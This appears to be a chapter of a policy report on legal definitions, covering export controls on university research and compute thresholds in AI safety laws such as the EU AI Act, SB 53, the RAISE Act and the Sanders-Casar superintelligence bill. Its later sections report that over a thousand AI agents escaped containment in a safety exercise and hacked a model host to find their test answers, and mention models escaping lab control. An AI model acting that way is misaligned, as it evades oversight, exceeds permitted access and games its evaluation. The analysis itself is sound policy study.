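The first figures come from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Australian Department of Defence's annual *Defence Export Controls Summary Report*. Each covers a financial year, July to June, so the new offences applied for four months of the first year and all of the second.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits issued under the Defence Trade Controls Act | 482 | 578 |
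| Prohibition notices under that Act | 0 | 0 |
| Applications withdrawn, made inactive or lapsed, under all export laws | 363 | 408 |
| Applications that officials treated as sensitive or complex, under all export laws | 5% | 18% |

Permits under the Act rose by 20 per cent, even though the AUKUS exemption removed the need for many of them. Section 10A may explain part of the rise, but the Department does not count those permits separately or say how many went to universities. The zero counts for prohibition notices do not show that every applicant received a permit. A prohibition notice forbids a particular activity, while refusing a permit is a separate decision that the reports do not count under this Act. An applicant who expects a refusal can also withdraw. Most of the rise in the share of sensitive cases came between two quarters, when it went from 6 to 22 per cent, which suggests that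 officials changed how they sort applications.

Universities have added their own precautions. Researchers do not have to keep records of work that qualifies as fundamental research, but UNSW's *Research Export Controls Procedure* (2025) encourages them to file a notification anyway, to document that they checked. When asked in February 2026 whether universities must check the nationality of staff who use listed technology, the Department answered that they should comply with the law, perhaps by adopting "best-practice compliance frameworks", which a cautious compliance officer would probably read as requiring the checks.

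The clearest changes to collaborations came through other channels. In August 2026 several universities paused doctoral applications from Iran because they could not tell whether the government wanted to bar students from sanctioned countries (Times Higher Education, *PhDs in limbo amid vague national security warnings*, 2026). When asked, the education department said that its advice covered formal partnerships and informal collaboration between researchers. *Australia's scrapping of university deals with China prompts security debate* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the government then ended two collaborations with Chinese institutions over national security risks, including one between the Australian National University and Shandong University. Informal links may also come under the Foreign Arrangements Scheme, a separate system that reviews deals with foreign governments and their institutions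 (Times Higher Education, *Australia to sharpen research security rules*, 2026).

These measures would affect students and researchers much as export controls do, but they do not depend on a list of controlled technologies. A pause on applicants from one country can exclude a student of medieval poetry, whose research could not require an export permit.

### The American directive

The United States adopted a similar exception four decades earlier. In August 1982, authors withdrew about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the Pentagon objected. Scientists protested, and in September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which set a policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If federally funded research at a university needed protection, the government was to classify it.

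Under the directive, officials must either classify a project, accepting the expense and the loss of foreign staff, or leave its results unrestricted. The directive instructs government agencies but gives researchers no right to sue. It protects only results, so equipment and borrowed designs can still need a licence. It also makes an exception for restrictions in statutes, which leaves room for export controls.

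BIS's fundamental research exclusion in the EAR follows much the same idea. In Ohio, the Malaysian student's project would be treated much as it is in Melbourne, free of controls while the group can publish and potentially controlled once a sponsor can forbid publication. The US rule is clearer on patents, because the EAR expressly allow a short delay. The Australian exception is more secure, because only Parliament can change it, while BIS could rewrite its exclusion in a rule that takes effect as soon as it is published.

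### The IEEE and Huawei

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in New York, publishes many leading journals in computing and electronics. In May 2019 BIS put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. Within two weeks the IEEE told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers. Manuscripts under review are not yet public, so the association feared that sending one to Huawei would be an unlicensed export.

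The exclusion for published information already covered manuscripts that their authors meant to publish, so the Entity List did not restrict sending them to Huawei staff. Chinese scientists were furious, and Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards. On 2 June, days after the ban became public, the IEEE lifted it, saying the Commerce Department had clarified the rules.

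In 2003 OFAC had told the IEEE that editing papers by authors in Iran could be a service that needed a licence, and it did not accept until April 2004 that the association's normal editing was exempt. The IEEE's lawyers had learned that officials might read a rule broadly, and a penalty would have done far more harm than losing some reviewers. GitHub removed the Tornado Cash code for the same reason.

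### Evidence on the effects

Studies of American science suggest that security measures can reduce research, although none of the three below isolates export controls.

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, used CVs and publication records to compare groups before and after US–China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to join an American doctoral programme. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent. Stricter visa checks and open hostility in that period could each have kept students away without any change in the control list.

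*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined a narrower cause: investigations of scientists over undisclosed foreign ties. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research, began these in 2018. The study used publications by more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere abroad. The output of scientists with Chinese collaborations fell relative to that of the other group. This is the strongest of the three designs because a general slump in international work would have affected both groups.

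The third is a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, reported by Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *Caught in the crossfire*. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and those who worried did not necessarily cancel projects.

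The benefits of tighter rules are even harder to measure, because a government that stops a technology transfer rarely publishes the details. The best argument for such rules is that people learn skills in a laboratory that never appear in a paper, such as how to stop a detector cracking as it cools. Every member of an open project learns these skills, including any who will later work for a foreign army. Walker-Munro thinks the Australian reform missed a chance to make advanced research secure. But a rule strict enough to keep these skills from a foreign army would have to cover projects whose results anyone can read, and most members of those projects have no connection to an army.

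Australia's category grew because Parliament restricted more ways of sharing technology that was already listed. The law bound universities and supervisors, and put students from non-exempt countries at risk of losing projects. Before the law took effect, universities narrowed the category by winning an exception for applied research, which protects them only while their sponsors let them publish. In the US case, the IEEE applied the Entity List to people the rules did not cover, but officials clarified the rules and the ban ended within days.

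## Definitions in AI safety law

Export, investment and sanctions rules mostly depend on who receives a technology. AI safety laws regulate the developer, whoever its customers are, because a model might help someone build a weapon or might itself escape the developer's control. Lawmakers therefore have to separate a few dangerous models from many harmless ones, preferably before the dangerous ones cause harm. Most have started with the amount of computing used to train a model.

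### Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The developer must document the model and summarise its training data.

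The EU AI Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", including any that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. It must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for instance because of its test results or number of users.

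Over time, the presumption covers more models that do not meet the definition. The most advanced models improve every year, so matching them gets harder, while training a model with 10^25 operations gets cheaper. The Commission can itself raise the threshold to correct this, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines an AI model very broadly. According to the text on CounselStack, a legal research site, the definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. This breadth does little harm because the duties apply only to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish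 a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold but a different financial test, based on spending $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the revenue test. A revenue test spares universities and small companies, but a start-up that has raised billions from investors and has no product to sell yet also counts as small.

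Members of Congress have adopted the same terms. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" among those the draft would define.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 took a different approach, setting up the voluntary scheme for showing models to officials before release. The boundary of a voluntary scheme matters less, because developers on either side of it can choose whether to join. But after the head of BIS hinted at consequences for declining, developers had reason to care whether officials expected them to take part.

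### The thresholds side by side

The table below includes two reporting rules from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

| Operations | Rule | What happens above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | US outbound investment rule | American investors in a Chinese developer must notify the Treasury | In force |
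| 10^23 | EU guidelines | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose | In force |
| 10^23, mainly biological data | Executive Order 14110 | The developer reports to the US government | Revoked in 2025 |
| 10^24, mainly biological data | US outbound investment rule | Americans may not invest in the Chinese developer | In force |
| 10^25 | US outbound investment rule | Americans may not invest in the Chinese developer | In force |
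| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The model is presumed to carry systemic risk | In force |
| 10^25 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development stops until a new department sets rules | Proposed |
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 | The developer reports to the US government | Revoked in 2025 |
| 10^26 | BIS entry for model weights | Exporting unpublished weights needs a licence | Never enforced, deleted in November 2026 |
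| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | The developer publishes reports and discloses incidents | In force |
| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety plans and disclose incidents | From January 2027 |
| 10^26 | S. 2938 | The developer joins a federal testing programme | Proposed |

Suppose a company in Boston with $40 million in revenue uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a language model, publishes the weights and offers the model in Europe. At the earlier estimate of about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per hour for an H100 in training, the training takes about 33 million chip-hours and costs about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour.

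The company has to notify the European Commission under the EU AI Act. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements, unless their model carries systemic risk. California and New York require nothing yet, and S. 2938 would not apply either. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require the company to stop work. If the company were Chinese, Americans could not invest in it.

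A year later the company uses another 7 × 10^25 operations to teach the model to write software by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. California law counts later training toward the total, which is now 1.1 × 10^26, so the company is a frontier developer. It must publish a report on the model, but it doesn't have to publish a plan because its revenue is too low.

The bill that would halt development has a threshold one-tenth as high as that of the California law, which mostly requires disclosure.

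### Does computing measure danger?

The computing power used to train a model is much easier to check than the danger the model poses. A developer knows how many chips it will use and for how long, so it can work out before training whether a law based on computing power will apply. An inspector can compare the developer's figures with electricity and cloud bills. Tests of a model's abilities come later, and their results depend on the tester's skill.

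A high threshold also exempts most people. Training with 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million in chip rental at the prices above, so no professor or volunteer is likely to reach that threshold by accident. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds on these grounds, but only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

However, the number of models above a fixed computing threshold grows over time. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025, about two years after OpenAI released the first, GPT-4. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

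They also tested a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on what its competitors did. BIS's exclusion for closed models that were no better than the best open model had a similar problem.

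The more serious objection is that a small amount of extra computing can now make a model much more capable. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train by the earlier estimate, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model, with about 147,000 more chip-hours, roughly 5 per cent of what V3 had needed, at a cost it put at $294,000.

Distillation can take even less compute. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning copied from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 per cent. Most of its ability came from the open model's original training, but a threshold that applied only to the new training would have counted almost no compute.

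Newer models don't always take more computing to train than their predecessors. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI had shifted effort to the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run.

Developers also use computing after training, by letting a model reason for longer or running many copies at once. None of the thresholds in the table includes this computing. It mattered in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The number of agents and their internet access contributed to the danger, regardless of how much computing was used to train them.

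Drafters can answer some of these objections by including more than a model's initial training. New York's legislators originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, and California counts the computing used in later fine-tuning. Neither rule would cover a 26-minute training run. Defenders of thresholds can reply that cheap copies usually arrive after the models they imitate, so rules for leading developers give governments some warning. The warning helps if officials use it to prepare, but the copy may lack the original's safeguards and come from a developer that no rule binds.

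Lawmakers could also regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research as a possible trigger. That trigger would cover a company that spends billions even if its next dangerous model were small, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

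Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, tried to define the danger itself in a bill they announced on 3 September 2026. By the time they introduced it on 23 September, its central definition had become narrower.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Today's leading chatbots arguably meet that test. The bill as introduced covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

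Under the newer wording, prosecutors must still choose which humans and which tasks to compare a system against. The choice matters because a model might beat the average adult at most written tasks and lose to specialists at many of them. There is also no safe way to test whether a system could destroy humanity.

The bill has two further categories. One is "advanced" AI, which is trained with at least 10^25 operations. The bill would pause its development immediately, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and approval before each public release.

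The widest category in the bill proposed by Sanders and Casar is the "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill as defining as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company.

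People could face up to 20 years in prison, and according to the sponsors' summary, companies would face a "corporate death penalty." The penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that this would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which describes today's models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Reason notes that it is debatable whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

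A defence lawyer could reply that a model automates the process of AI research only if it does all of the research, and American courts tend to resolve real doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. But a company whose model had doubled the speed of its research would still have reason to worry.

The sponsors made their public case in September, before Reason's article, and it accepts much of the premise. They see today's models as the problem. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites models that escaped control at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and promises by all three companies to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. On this view, a ban that didn't affect the leading laboratories would be pointless. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial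 superintelligence*, quotes supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom expects an "existential catastrophe" on the current path. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI.

This answers the complaint about leading laboratories much better than the complaint about everyone else. If the precursor ban applies to models of any size, it covers a poker program that bluffs, because the program has the capacity to deceive humans. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model that can find and exploit software flaws would possess a banned system. A safety researcher who trains a small model to lie in order to learn how to detect lying would also possess one, unless an exemption applies. Drafters could protect these people by limiting the ban to models above the bill's compute threshold, but the ban would then miss small models that are good at designing pathogens.

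The precursor ban is also hard to reconcile with the pause, because a company could not resume work on a model with one of the six traits even after the department had issued its rules. According to the first summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but nobody knows how to make a capable model unable to deceive.

Critics who want some regulation thought the bill went too far. Marcus (2026), responding to the September announcement in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and would consider a pause lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, rejected the whole idea and argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and lower costs.

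The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that he thought might attract Republicans. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He would need to define the term, because the current bill uses it once without defining it.

### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September, six days after Sanders introduced his bill, President Trump signed an order that uses a similar word for almost the opposite purpose. Executive Order 14434 tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The only consultation the order cites is a poll of his social media followers, according to *Trump orders US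 agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The order changes what agencies write in letters, press statements, websites and policy documents. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and otherwise applies only as far as the law allows. It defines super intelligence (SI) as whatever American law already defines as AI, so a spam filter that met the 2020 definition of AI now also counts as SI. The order does not add or remove any company's legal duties, and a president cannot rewrite a statute by order. It does not affect the laws of California, New York or the EU.

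An instruction to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, might matter later. It gave him 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. No draft appears to have become public by early December, though he may have sent one to Congress privately.

If Congress replaced the definition, the change could carry over to other legislation that refers to it. The bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, for example, defines AI by reference to the 2020 statute. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee refers to a 2018 defence statute instead, so the two could end up with different definitions. American courts often read a reference to a specific section as meaning that section as it stood when Congress adopted the reference, so the meaning of AI in a law might also depend on when the law was passed.

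The Sanders bill defines superintelligence as a machine that surpasses people at most tasks, while the order's definition includes software that sorts e-mail. If a future law restricted "super intelligence" without defining it, companies and judges would have to guess which meaning applied.

### Tools that limit growth

Drafters who expect a category to grow can build in limits, and each limit costs something.

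**Public comment** narrowed Britain's legal definition of the AI sector and stopped BIS's 2015 proposal on intrusion software. But it takes months, and the advance warning can defeat a control's purpose. For example, a developer who hears that officials may restrict its model weights could publish them first. An agency can instead issue a rule immediately and take comments afterwards, but BIS has often done this and seldom changed its rules much in response.

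Expiry dates force officials to justify a control again, but they also let a control lapse for reasons unrelated to danger, as the one on geospatial software did. The pause in the Sanders bill would end with an event instead of on a set date, so it would continue if Congress never gave the new department enough money to hire its staff.

Lawmakers can instead impose a duty to review. From 2027, California's technology department must assess the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature does not have to adopt them. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without new legislation, so it can respond faster. S. 2938 would give officials less freedom. Its threshold is 10^26, according to the summary on Congress Docket, and a new definition would need Congress's approval. This would protect developers from a sudden expansion, but the threshold could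 also stay in place long after smaller models had become dangerous.

**Exclusions for research and open models** protect the people whom broad categories most often catch by accident. The EU excludes models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so an exclusion this wide can exempt some of the most dangerous stages of a model's development. A drafter could limit the exclusion to tests without internet access, but inspectors would then need to check that the tests met this condition.

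Open models pose the reverse problem, since excluding them rewards a company for publishing a model that it could not lawfully sell. S. 2938 prevents this by counting an open-source release as deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki. A volunteer group could not survive even one day's fine. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude most volunteers, but only while that much computation remains expensive.

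**Appeals** catch mistakes in particular cases. Under the EU's Act, a developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a new assessment after six months, and can go to court. But officials then have to explain their evidence, some of which may be secret, and a judge might suspend a restriction that later proves justified. A developer that can't appeal has to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June. Giving officials a short deadline to defend an order before a judge, as the Supreme Court did with film censors, would let the order take effect immediately and still limit how long a mistake could last.

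AI safety categories have grown mainly because training keeps getting cheaper while the thresholds stay fixed. The state laws bind a few large developers, whereas the Sanders bill could apply to people who only possess a model. Legislators narrowed New York's law with a revenue test. The Sanders bill's sponsors tightened its definition of superintelligence before introducing it, but its precursor list remains very broad.
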